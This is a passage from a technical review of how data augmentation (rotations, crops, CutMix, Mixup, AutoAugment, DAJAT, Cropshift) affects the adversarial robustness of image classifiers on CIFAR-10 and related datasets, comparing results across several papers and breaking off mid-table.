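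Their adversarial training results are the most relevant to the dispute because they include clean accuracy. The network was a VGG16, a standard convolutional design, and the attack was PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives accuracy on test images randomly rotated by up to 180°.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no rotations | 44.9% | 80.1% | 33.1% |
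| Adversarial, rotations up to ±180° | 32.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| Ordinary with rotations, then gradual adversarial | 37.2% | 66.6% | 63.0% |

Adding full rotations lowered robust accuracy by 12.1 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 25.5 points. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, 56% stayed correct under attack when it was trained without rotations, and 60% when it was trained with them. The network trained on rotations was worse at recognising objects, but its correct answers were no easier to overturn. This doesn't fit the mechanism in the dot example, where the classifier stays perfectly accurate but its answers become fragile.

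The final row shows that part of the loss came from how the network was trained. Kamath and colleagues first trained it on rotated images without attacks. They then began adversarial training with rotations of up to 120° and a budget of 2/255, and raised both in steps to 180° and 8/255 as the learning rate fell. This schedule recovered 4.4 points of robust accuracy and 12 points of clean accuracy compared with full-strength training from the start. The order of training also mattered, because robust accuracy fell to zero when they trained a robust network further on rotated images without attacks.

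Rotations of up to 180° also change images far more than crops and flips do. They can turn a lorry upside down, which is rare in the test set, whereas a crop that shifts the lorry 3 pixels to the left produces an image like those in the test set. On CIFAR-10, Kamath and colleagues combined these random rotations with crops and flips, so their comparison shows the effect of adding a harsher transformation to standard augmentation, not the effect of removing crops and flips.

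They also proved a trade-off on an artificial task similar to the one Tramèr and Boneh used. It has one strong feature, which is correct with probability p and which shifts leave in place, and many weak features whose pattern changes when they shift. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* limits the attacker to an L∞ budget of 4/√d, which is enough to reverse the weak features. If a classifier has accuracy A on shifted inputs, its accuracy under attack can be at most

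1 − A · (1 − p)/p

This limit depends heavily on p. For a classifier that is right on 97% of shifted inputs, the limit is 35% when p is 0.6 but 95% when p is 0.95. When p is 0.95, accuracy under shifts hardly conflicts with accuracy under attack, because a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time under both. The theorem therefore supports the case against augmentation only for tasks where the features that resist attack are unreliable on their own.

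### Why a result of no trade-off doesn't settle the matter

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They considered transformation sets, groups of images that small rotations and shifts can turn into one another. They assumed that each image belongs to exactly one set and that the correct label depends only on the set. They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier with the lowest loss on the worst image in each set also has the lowest loss on unmodified images.

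This is because the best prediction for one image in a set is also the best for all the others, so a model can give them all the same answer without losing accuracy. L∞ budgets don't divide images into separate sets like this, because the same altered image can be within the allowed distance of two different photographs.

Yang and colleagues encouraged invariance by penalizing the difference between a network's predictions for an image and for a rotated or shifted copy. One version of the penalty has the same form as the TRADES penalty, but uses a rotation or shift instead of a change to the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it removed about a fifth of the errors that remained under the worst small rotation or shift.

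Their theorem compares clean accuracy with robustness to rotations and shifts, and doesn't cover L∞ or L2 attacks. The dot example satisfies both this theorem and the one by Singla and colleagues. The linear classifier that ignores position loses no clean accuracy, because it labels every shifted dot correctly, but the L2 distance to its boundary is 32 times smaller. Evidence that invariance doesn't reduce clean accuracy is therefore not evidence that it preserves adversarial robustness.

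### Networks with symmetry built in

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that networks with more symmetry in their design are harder to attack, the opposite of what we would expect if invariance itself caused the damage. They studied equivariant networks, whose internal responses change in a predictable way when the input changes. Ordinary convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, since moving the image moves the responses with it. Wang and colleagues added layers that are equivariant to quarter-turn rotations or to changes of scale, and trained the networks without adversarial examples.

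On CIFAR-100, with an L∞-style budget of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, an ordinary network had 2.5% accuracy under PGD. Adding a rotation branch raised this to 24.7%, and using both rotation and scale branches raised it to 29.6%. On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network built entirely from rotation-equivariant layers had 52.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, compared with 54.0% for an adversarially trained ordinary network.

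These would be remarkable figures for a network that had never trained on an attacked image. Kamath and colleagues' VGG16, which had ordinary training, scored 0.05% at 8/255. But Wang and colleagues measured robustness with PGD and its one-step version, FGSM. PGD can greatly overstate robustness, so the 52.4% needs testing with AutoAttack before it can count as evidence against the claim that augmentation weakens robustness.

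Their other results are less consistent. On blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded CIFAR-10 images, attacked with a budget of 0.01, the network with a rotation branch averaged 13.6%, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network. The network with both rotation and scale branches, which did best on CIFAR-100, averaged 3.0%.

The theory in the same paper also supports less than the headline claim. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient of a rotation-equivariant network has the same size at an image and at its rotated copies. The network is therefore equally sensitive at all four orientations, but this doesn't make the sensitivity small. They also argue that such networks react less to changes that follow the symmetry, but acknowledge that the networks remain susceptible to other changes. An L∞ attack adds a slightly different amount to each pixel, which almost never amounts to rotating the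 image.

Resistance to rotations themselves is better established. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which rotation-equivariant networks were much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. That result applies to attackers who rotate the image, not to those who change its pixel values within an L∞ or L2 budget.

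## The case that the kind and amount of augmentation decide

Other researchers think the question debated so far, whether to augment at all, is the wrong one. In their view, robustness rises as augmentation gets stronger, peaks and then falls. Where it peaks depends on the type of augmentation, the size of the network and the rest of the training recipe. Their evidence comes from adversarial training, mostly on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and most of it compares crops and flips with stronger augmentation.

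### Early tests beyond crops and flips

The first results were discouraging. Rice and colleagues tried Cutout and Mixup as remedies for robust overfitting. Both reduced it, but neither did better at the end of training than ordinary adversarial training with early stopping. Combining them with early stopping brought no significant gain. Only adding unlabelled photographs to the training set gave better models, and only at certain epochs, with test performance varying greatly between epochs.

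Gowal and colleagues tested a wider range of augmentations in the same year. RandAugment picks a few operations at random from a fixed list and applies them all at one chosen strength. AugMix blends several altered copies of the same image. Colour jitter randomly changes an image's colours, and their version also turned 20% of the images grey.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
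| Crops and flips | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| AutoAugment | 86.24% | 50.37% |
| AugMix | 82.05% | 50.12% |
| RandAugment | 85.01% | 47.37% |
| Crops, flips and random greyscale | 84.29% | 51.49% |
| The same with strong colour jitter | 83.43% | 49.51% |

None of the three ready-made schemes improved robustness, and RandAugment lowered it by 3.4 points. The last two rows suggest a peak in robustness, since turning some images grey raised it slightly and adding strong jitter lowered it by 2 points. Weaker jitter gave results in between, though robustness didn't fall steadily as the jitter got stronger.

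Stronger augmentation can do better than it did in these tests. Gowal and colleagues used default settings, which other researchers had tuned mainly for ordinary training on ImageNet. It is also unclear what they compared, because AutoAugment as originally published includes crops, flips and Cutout as well as colour and shape changes. Li and Spratling point out that some later papers may have used only the colour and shape changes.

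### How weight averaging changed the result

Rebuffi and colleagues found that the same kinds of augmentation raised robust accuracy when they evaluated averaged weights. Their method keeps a second set of parameters, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training still uses θ, and only evaluation uses θ′. They set τ to 0.999, so the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 steps, or about 10 epochs at their batch size.

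Averaging the parameters of training snapshots works much like averaging the predictions of many models. The two are equivalent if the output changes linearly with the parameters, and adversarially trained networks are fairly close to linear over short distances in parameter space. Averaged predictions are better than those of the individual models when the models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Under robust overfitting, the snapshots aren't equally accurate, because each later one is worse than the one before and makes the average worse. An augmentation that stops this decline therefore makes averaging more useful, even if it doesn't improve any single snapshot.

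The first test of this idea used Mixup. Without averaging, Mixup's robust accuracy didn't decline late in training, but it peaked well below that of padded crops. With averaging, Mixup overtook padded crops. CutMix also prevented the decline. Cutout did not, and it gained less from averaging than CutMix.

Rebuffi and colleagues then checked whether the snapshots made different mistakes. They took three from a single CutMix run, all with about the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right.

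They also varied how far back the average reached. A longer average was always better with CutMix, but with padded crops the best τ was 0.9925, which covers only about 133 steps, or less than one and a half epochs. Averages longer than that included too many overfitted snapshots.

Averaging helped CutMix much more than it helped padded crops. On a WideResNet-28-10, a fairly large network with 36 million parameters, it raised robust accuracy from 53.66% to 54.44% with padded crops, and from about 52.5% to 57.50% for a single CutMix model. CutMix was therefore about a point worse than padded crops without averaging and 3 points better with it. This would explain why earlier tests missed the benefit. Gowal and colleagues had found that averaging helped, but they tested augmentations on a baseline without it.

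### Which alterations helped, and at what strength

The next table compares augmentations on the same network, all with weight averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues trained with TRADES for 400 epochs and measured robustness with a combination of attacks whose results nearly match AutoAttack's.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padded crops | 54.44% |
| RandAugment | 55.46% |
| Mixup | 55.62% |
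| AutoAugment with padded crops | 55.68% |
| RandAugment without its three most harmful operations | 56.51% |
| CutMix | 57.50% |
| CutMix with the reduced RandAugment | 58.09% |

Without any augmentation, the averaged network had 49.74% robust accuracy, so robustness kept rising well past the level of standard augmentation. Differences of a point or less mean little, because Rebuffi and colleagues trained two models for each setting and kept the one that did better on 1,024 validation images, and each RandAugment result is the best from a search over several strengths.

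The best augmentation strength depended on the method. Mixup draws its blending proportions from a distribution with one parameter, α, and a small α makes most blends nearly identical to one of the two original images. Robust accuracy was highest with mild blending, at α = 0.2, and fell as α increased. Cutout and CutMix worked better with large patches than small ones, and best with patches 20 pixels wide, which can cover 39% of the image.

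Rebuffi and colleagues suggest this is because patches leave fine detail intact. A CutMix image contains real texture from one photograph or the other at almost every point, whereas Mixup lays two textures on top of each other. To test this, they trained with one RandAugment operation at a time and compared each result with the median. Invert, which produces a photographic negative, scored 5 to 7 points below the median. Posterize, which reduces the number of distinct pixel values, scored 4 points below at the higher of two strengths. Solarize, which inverts only the brighter pixels, scored 2 points below at the lower strength but slightly above the median at the higher one.

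These differences come from the small validation set, where each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The result for Invert is convincing despite that error, but the result for Solarize is not. Most of the other operations were within a point of the median, so the experiment identifies a few harmful operations but can't rank the rest.

The main result came from a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters. CutMix with averaging gave it 60.07% robust accuracy and 87.25% clean accuracy, compared with 57.14% and 85.29% for the earlier recipe of Gowal and colleagues. In 2021 this was the best published result on CIFAR-10 for a model trained without outside images. Models trained on large sets of generated images have since passed 70% robust accuracy.

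### Hardness

To study the amount of augmentation directly, Li and Spratling needed a common scale for a rotation, a brightness change and a missing patch. They first adversarially trained a network without augmentation, then attacked it on plain test images and on altered ones:

hardness = robust accuracy on plain images / robust accuracy on altered images

Their network had 46.93% robust accuracy on plain images. Rotating the images by 3° lowered accuracy to about 45%, a hardness of 1.04, and rotating them by 31° lowered it to about 15%, a hardness of 3.12. They chose seven hardness levels between these two values and found the matching strengths for each of twelve transformations. For contrast, these strengths ranged from a slight fade to half the original contrast.

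They then trained new networks with each transformation at each level, applying it to half of the training images. To separate hardness from variety, they removed as much randomness as possible. For instance, Cutout always blanked out the same part of each image.

Robust overfitting became milder as hardness increased, but accuracy followed a more complicated path:

1. At the lowest levels, some transformations raised both clean and robust accuracy. Cropping did this at levels 1 and 2.
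2. At moderate levels, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy kept rising.
3. When Li and Spratling stacked several strong augmentations, both fell.

They attribute the pattern to the network's limited capacity. Harder images reduce overfitting, but the network also has to fit them while resisting attacks. If the images get too hard, it can no longer fit them well, and the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of less overfitting.

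If this is right, larger networks should tolerate harder augmentation. Li and Spratling compared a deep but very narrow WideResNet-34-1 with a PreAct ResNet-18. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs. TrivialAugment is similar to AutoAugment but needs no search for the best combination of operations.

| Augmentation | WideResNet-34-1 | PreAct ResNet-18 |
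|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 45.11% | 48.21% |
| With Cutout, size tuned for each network | 45.22% | 49.18% |
| With AutoAugment and Cutout | 42.62% | 49.15% |
| With TrivialAugment and Cutout | 42.06% | 48.83% |

AutoAugment lowered the narrow network's score by 2.5 points and raised the ResNet-18's by about a point. The best Cutout patch was 8 pixels wide for the narrow network and 20 for the ResNet-18. The same augmentation can therefore be too strong for one network and too weak for another, which is the strongest reason to distrust a single answer about whether augmentation helps.

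The hardness scale worked poorly for shifts. Larger shifts had no steady effect on overfitting, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. At level 3, where the shift was 4 pixels, overfitting and final robust accuracy returned to about their values without augmentation. Li and Spratling suggest that most CIFAR-10 objects sit near the centre, so a larger shift removes a little more background and widens the black strip on the other side without making the image much harder to learn from. They call this a defect in their measure. Standard crops are shifts of up to 4 pixels, so the scale is least informative about the main augmentation in dispute.

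### Diversity and Cropshift

Diversity is the variety of altered images at a given hardness. Li and Spratling varied the number of different transformations, the number of places where a transformation can act, and the spread of strengths around a fixed average, without reducing diversity to one number. As described earlier, using more kinds of transformation and placing crops randomly reduced overfitting and raised final accuracy. Randomly placed Cutout patches had the same effect.

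To test the third kind of diversity, Li and Spratling started with every image at level 4 and gradually widened the range to levels 1 to 7, keeping the average at 4. A wider range raised clean accuracy for almost every transformation, but it clearly improved robustness only for rotation and for the fixed versions of cropping and Cutout. Diversity usually helped and rarely hurt, while more hardness helped only up to a point. They therefore recommend using as much diversity as possible and choosing the hardness to suit the network.

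Standard padded crops are poor on both counts. A single random offset determines both which part of the photograph is cut off and where the rest ends up. If the crop loses 3 columns on the left, the remaining picture always moves 3 pixels to the left. The amount lost also varies from nothing to 4 rows and 4 columns, so the size of the padding doesn't set a single level of hardness.

Cropshift chooses the crop and its position separately. It removes a set number of lines (rows and columns), divided at random among the four sides, and places the remaining rectangle at a random position on a black 32 × 32 background. Eight lines can be divided among the sides in 165 ways, which gives 3,333 possible images when every position of the remaining rectangle is counted. Padded crops with the usual 4-pixel padding can remove 8 lines in only four ways, one for each corner.

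Li and Spratling developed IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"), which combines Cropshift with flips, random colour or shape changes, and Random Erasing, which removes a randomly sized rectangle. They searched for the probabilities and strengths that gave the best robustness, then trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and no weight averaging. At the best checkpoint, robust accuracy was 50.74%, up from 48.21% with crops and flips, and clean accuracy rose from 82.50% to 83.96%. At the last checkpoint, robust accuracy was 49.99%, still higher than the baseline's best. Augmentation can therefore help without weight averaging, although averaging added roughly another point.

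Cropshift contributed only a small part of the gain. When Li and Spratling replaced it with padded crops and retuned the strength, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint fell by 0.6 points, to 50.15%. The search over strengths also gave IDBH an advantage over AutoAugment and TrivialAugment, which Li and Spratling didn't tune. They did tune Cutout and CutMix for each network, and IDBH beat both by at least a point on the ResNet-18.

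### Why strong augmentation can move training away from the test

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, explain the rise and fall differently. They treat augmented images as one kind of data and test images as another, and use a standard bound on how well a model transfers between the two:

test error ≤ error on augmented images + ½ · distance between the two kinds of image + λ

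Here λ is the lowest total error that a single model of the given type can have on both kinds of image. More varied training images reduce overfitting and can lower the first term. Stronger augmentation increases the distance, and a small network has a larger λ because it can't fit both kinds well. The bound shows how the same augmentation can both help and hurt, but it doesn't predict where the peak will be.

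Their experiments with AutoAugment fit this account. A ResNet-18 trained with crops and flips had 50.00% robust accuracy on ordinary test images, and one trained with AutoAugment had 48.11%. On test images altered by AutoAugment, the second network did better, with 43.22% against 37.07%. It had learned to resist attacks on strongly altered images, but this used part of its limited capacity, and the normal test doesn't include such images. They measured all these figures with GAMA, a strong gradient attack whose results were usually a few tenths of a point above AutoAttack's.

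Removing the shears, rotations and shifts from AutoAugment raised robust accuracy from 48.11% to 48.80% and clean accuracy from 82.54% to 83.70%. The spatial operations therefore accounted for some of AutoAugment's loss of robustness, but the reduced version was still less robust than crops and flips alone. Brightness changes alone gave 46.42% robust accuracy and contrast changes 46.54%, both lower than full AutoAugment, while changes in colour balance gave 49.87%.

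These results differ from those of Rebuffi and colleagues, in which brightness and contrast were slightly better than the median operation. The training recipes, networks and augmentation strengths all differed. A list of good and bad operations from one experiment may not hold in another.

Addepalli and colleagues also argue that attacks widen the gap between augmented and ordinary images, which would make adversarial training more sensitive to strong augmentation. They measured the gap with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images using features from a separately trained network. The distance for AutoAugment rose from 37.6 without an attack to 43.8 with one, but the distance for crops and flips rose more, from 24.0 to 33.4. By this measure, AutoAugment moves images further from the test set than crops and flips do, and attacks don't widen that difference.

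### Training on mild and strong versions together

Their remedy, called DAJAT, trains on several versions of each photograph at once. One version has only crops and flips, and the others also have AutoAugment. The network shares almost all its parameters between them but keeps separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values:

output = γ · (value − μ) / σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the value over the current batch, and γ and β are learned. (This β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES.) If a single normalization layer handles both mild and strong versions, its statistics and learned values have to suit both. DAJAT stores a separate set for each and uses only the mild set at test time. These layers hold about 0.05% of the network's parameters, so strong augmentation still affects nearly all the parameters.

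DAJAT also adds a penalty when the network gives different predictions for different versions of the same photograph. The penalty raised clean accuracy by about a point and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The table shows results for a ResNet-18. A strong version is one made with AutoAugment followed by crops and flips.

| Versions of each photograph | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
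|---|---|---|
| One mild | 82.41% | 50.00% |
| Two mild | 83.93% | 49.88% |
| Two strong | 84.68% | 49.71% |
| One mild and one strong | 85.60% | 51.27% |
| One mild and three strong | 86.67% | 51.81% |
| One mild and three strong, shared normalisation | 86.68% | 43.57% |

The second and third rows are controls showing that processing each photograph twice doesn't by itself improve robustness, and that the gain requires both kinds of image. Sharing the normalisation layers lowered robust accuracy by more than 8 points but didn't reduce clean accuracy, so a test on unattacked images would not have revealed the problem. On a larger WideResNet-34-10, with one mild and two strong versions, the drop from sharing them was 3.4 points.

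DAJAT's main advantage over a strong baseline is in clean accuracy. The baseline combined TRADES with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, a method that trains the network to tolerate harmful changes to its parameters. Trained for 200 epochs with crops and flips, it reached 81.99% clean accuracy and 51.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. DAJAT, using one mildly augmented and two strongly augmented versions of each image, reached 85.99% and 51.48% in 110 epochs, with about the same computation per epoch. When Addepalli and colleagues trained DAJAT for 200 epochs and gradually increased the number of attack steps, its robust accuracy rose to 52.50%.

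### Other datasets, budgets and network sizes

Stronger augmentation also helps outside the usual CIFAR-10 test, by varying amounts. Rebuffi and colleagues compared CutMix with their baseline in several other settings, always with weight averaging. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. The perturbation budget is 8/255 in L∞ except in the first row.

| Setting | Network | Baseline | CutMix |
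|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 128/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 74.50% | 76.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 21.83% | 23.83% |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% |
| CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 66.56% |

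The gain on SVHN is probably small because house-number photographs often show neighbouring digits, so a pasted patch can add another digit to an image that already has several. IDBH suits these images better. Li and Spratling measured an increase from 47.48% to 54.56% on SVHN with a PreAct ResNet-18, although their baseline had no augmentation, which inflates the gain.

The last two rows support the argument about capacity. With half a million extra photographs, the smaller network already had plenty of variety to fit, and CutMix lowered its robust accuracy by a point. The larger network still gained slightly from CutMix. The best amount of augmentation therefore depends on both the size of the network and how much other data is available.

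Addepalli and colleagues found one of the biggest gains on larger images, using ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 128 × 128 pixels. DAJAT with one mild and two strong versions of each image reached 62.31% robust accuracy, compared with 57.40% for TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, and clean accuracy rose from 82.73% to 86.01%. They attribute this to the small amount of training data relative to the difficulty of the task. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, robust accuracy rose by closer to 2 points. ImageNette has far fewer classes and images than the full ImageNet, so the result may not carry over.

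Small networks give the least consistent results, even for CutMix. On a ResNet-18, Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Li and Spratling tuned CutMix for a PreAct ResNet-18 and gained 1.5 points of robust accuracy without averaging. Addepalli and colleagues reached 50.00% robust accuracy with crops and flips, but only 41.57% when they added CutMix to their own recipe and 47.65% after adopting improvements from other work.

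Training length may account for some of this disagreement. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, and Li and Spratling gave CutMix more epochs than their other augmentations because it took longer to converge. Addepalli and colleagues normally trained for 110 epochs. If training stops too early, the network has had to learn from harder images without getting the full benefit of reduced overfitting, so a useful augmentation can look harmful.

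## Does the answer differ for ordinary training?

Ordinary training doesn't include attacked images, so the network has very little resistance to attack, and the usual tests can't detect the effect of augmentation. Researchers have to test with much smaller perturbations. Two papers from one group did so, and their results on crops and flips seem to conflict.

### Why the usual budget hides the effect

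Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 94.1%. Its robust accuracy was 66.5% at an L∞ budget of 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 still had 61.6% at 8/255. The attacks were targeted, so they had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

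Ordinary networks fail so quickly because small changes to many pixel values add up, as they do in the Gaussian problem that Schmidt and colleagues analysed. Ordinary training rewards scoring the correct class well above the others but doesn't limit this combined effect, and for most images, changing pixel values by 1 to 3 steps out of 255 is enough to eliminate the correct class's lead. An augmentation that doubled the smallest successful change from 1/255 to 2/255 would make the network much more robust, but its accuracy at 8/255 would still be about zero.

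Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with eleven augmentation schemes and attacked them at four L∞ budgets. Robust accuracy ranged from roughly 5% to 40% at 1/255, but only from 0% to 12% at 2/255 and from 0% to 2% at 4/255. At 8/255, every network's robust accuracy was below 0.3%.

One solution is to shrink the budget. For ordinarily trained networks, *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses a quarter of the usual budgets, or 2/255 in L∞ and 0.125 in L2. Another is to find the smallest change that fools the network on each image and average the sizes, which gives a usable number however fragile the network is. Crawford and colleagues did something similar for changes that alter the features a network relies on. The average L∞ size was about 3/255 for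 an ordinary network and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one.

### When a failed attack looks like robustness

PGD can also fail when a network is so confident that its gradients vanish, a problem Croce and Hein found in a published defence. The image then counts as robust even if a small change would make the network misclassify it.

Augmentation can change how often a gradient attack succeeds because it changes the network's confidence. A network trained without augmentation can become almost certain about its training images, whereas Mixup's blended labels discourage certainty. A short gradient attack could therefore succeed more often against a Mixup network even if that network's decision boundaries were no closer to the images. Running the attack for longer is a partial check, but adding a measure that needs no gradient is a better one.

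### Ten steps against a hundred

An earlier paper from Eghbal-zadeh's group, *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), compared three kinds of augmentation in ordinary training. The first, which the group called classical augmentation, combined padded crops and flips with rotations of up to 2° and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation. The second was Mixup. The third replaced training photographs with pictures from GANs, which are image generators trained to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones.

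The group trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, three times for each setting. They augmented each training image with a fixed probability, which they varied across settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then attacked the networks using PGD with L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, for both 10 and 100 steps.

Classical augmentation gave by far the lowest clean error, at best 5.39%, with an augmentation probability of 0.8. Mixup reduced clean error less, and GAN images hardly changed it. Under attack, GAN images gave the lowest robust error. Mixup networks were the easiest to fool in all four tests, and more Mixup made them easier to fool. So a method can improve clean accuracy and still make a network easier to fool.

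Using more classical augmentation raised robust error under 100-step attacks but not under 10-step ones. (The paper isn't entirely consistent, because it also lists one of the two 10-step attacks among those where robust error rose as classical augmentation reduced clean error.) The longer attack is the better test, since it can only be closer to the worst case, so the 10-step result probably makes classical augmentation look better than it is.

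But the longer attack also pushed all the networks towards zero robust accuracy, and the gaps between augmentations narrowed. The L2 budget of 0.5 is especially uninformative, because in the group's later experiments with ResNet-18s, no CIFAR-10 network kept more than 2% robust accuracy at that budget under a 100-step attack.

The group also tested L∞ budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 (about 8/255, 13/255 and 26/255), and networks trained with more classical augmentation had lower robust error. This is weak evidence that augmentation helps. A thorough attack reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero at 8/255, so any sizeable difference at these budgets is more likely to come from PGD missing adversarial examples than from real robustness.

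A further analysis estimated the influence of each training image, which is how much the loss on a test image would change if that training image had more weight in training. For all three kinds of augmentation, augmented images had a wider spread of influence than original ones, both helpful and harmful. The network sees each original many times and fits it closely, so it has less left to learn from that image. With Mixup, the influence on attacked test images shifted towards the harmful side, in line with the attack results.

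### Classical augmentation compared with none

The 2024 paper by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues avoids some of these problems by using smaller budgets. For their main results, they chose an L2 budget of 0.1 and an L∞ budget of 1/255 because these were just large enough to reveal differences between the networks. All attacks ran for 100 steps. They trained three ResNet-18s per setting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared each augmentation with training on unaltered images. They also tested Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and generated images in combination with classical augmentation.

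They rated the overall effect on robustness in words, not numbers. The last two columns of the table below come from a separate CIFAR-10 measurement, explained later.

| Augmentation | Robustness, used alone | Robustness, with classical | Near non-robust features, alone | Near non-robust features, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Much higher | – | 13.4% | – |
| Mixup | Much lower | Slightly higher | 52.8% | 9.3% |
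| CutMix | Much lower | Slightly higher | 53.7% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | Slightly lower | Much higher | 28.2% | 4.9% |
| Generated images | About the same | Slightly higher | 38.8% | 12.3% |

Classical augmentation greatly improved robustness on both datasets. No combination of classical augmentation with the newer methods was rated higher than classical augmentation alone. Using more Mixup or CutMix on its own steadily reduced robustness.

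Better clean accuracy may explain part of the gain from classical augmentation, but it can't explain the whole ranking. CutMix on its own greatly improved clean accuracy but made the networks much easier to fool. So did Manifold Mixup, a variant that blends the network's internal responses instead of the images.

To check robustness without gradients, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues defined decision-function roughness. They took each test image xᵢ, drew n random points yᵢⱼ at a fixed distance from it, and counted how often the prediction changed:

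roughness = average over i and j of 1[ f(xᵢ) ≠ f(yᵢⱼ) ]

The bracket equals 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Roughness was highly correlated with robust error for both datasets and both norms. Classical augmentation gave smooth networks at every probability, while more Mixup gave rougher ones. The 2020 paper uses the same measure under another name, with 1,000 random points per image, and its values around test images were also highest for Mixup. Random points can detect a nearby boundary that PGD misses because of overconfidence, so these results make it unlikely that Mixup's poor showing is only an artefact of the attack.

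Roughness is still a poor estimate of robustness in absolute terms. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues present it as approximating the chance that some point within the budget changes the prediction, but it averages over random points rather than finding the worst one. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, roughness was between about 0.3% and 1%, whereas PGD with an L2 budget of 0.1 fooled the networks on roughly 50% to 90% of images. The gap arises because a random change of length ε in d dimensions moves an image only about ε/√d towards or away from a flat boundary (ε/55 on CIFAR-10), so roughness counts the few images that lie extremely close to a boundary.

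The nearest-neighbour measure is harder to interpret. It uses two published sets of altered CIFAR-10 images. One contains non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. The other contains features that an adversarially trained network relies on. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues passed 10,000 images from each set and 10,000 augmented images through a separate network, and reduced the responses to 100 numbers per image. They recorded whether each augmented image's nearest neighbour was another augmented image, a robust one or a non-robust one.

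They suggest that a high share of non-robust neighbours may cause fragility, which fits the figures for the single augmentations fairly well but not some others from the same experiment. CutMix images also had the highest share of robust neighbours, at 30.1%, compared with 8.8% for classical augmentation. Adding Mixup to classical augmentation reduced the non-robust share from 13.4% to 9.3%, yet the combination was rated less robust than classical augmentation alone. The measure may mostly reflect how closely the augmented images resemble one another.

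### Why the two papers seem to disagree

More classical augmentation raised robust error under a 100-step attack in the 2020 paper, but classical augmentation greatly reduced it in the 2024 paper, which also used 100 steps. The choice of operations doesn't explain the difference. Both papers used crops with 4-pixel padding and the same range of colour changes, although the 2024 paper lists the crops only in its appendix and its main text mentions just rotation, colour changes and flips.

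The 2020 paper mostly ranks classical augmentation against Mixup and GAN images and tracks the trend as the probability rises, while the 2024 paper tests whether each method beats no augmentation. The 2020 paper also reports that classical augmentation made networks somewhat more robust, so the papers conflict less than they first appear to.

The difference in results probably comes mostly from the attack budgets. The 2020 experiment used L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, which are 2.5 and 5 times the later paper's 0.1. At those sizes the attack succeeds on most images, so the ranking depends on the few that remain, and these may include images for which PGD failed to find an adversarial example that exists. The papers also used different networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, and nobody has repeated the 2020 experiment at the smaller budgets to separate the two explanations.

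The 2024 result deserves more weight because the networks differ clearly at the attack budgets it used and the roughness measurements are consistent with it. It supports using mild classical augmentations together, but not crops or flips individually, since neither paper tests them separately from the colour changes and rotations. The result also doesn't extend to harsher transformations. Kamath and colleagues found that widening the range of rotations or shifts in ordinary training made networks less robust to L∞ attacks.

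### Attacks that a small shift can undo

The adversarial examples that succeed at the small budgets may also be of a different kind. Crawford and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Some adversarial examples add or remove patterns that help to predict the class, and these tend to fool other networks trained on the same data. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit a weak spot in one particular network.

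To tell them apart, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points. They measured how far the four networks' average prediction moved between the original image and the attacked one, and divided this by the typical distance between the predictions for genuine images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the attack moved the average prediction as much as swapping the image for a genuine one from the wrong class, and a score near 0 means that it barely moved the prediction. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

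| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
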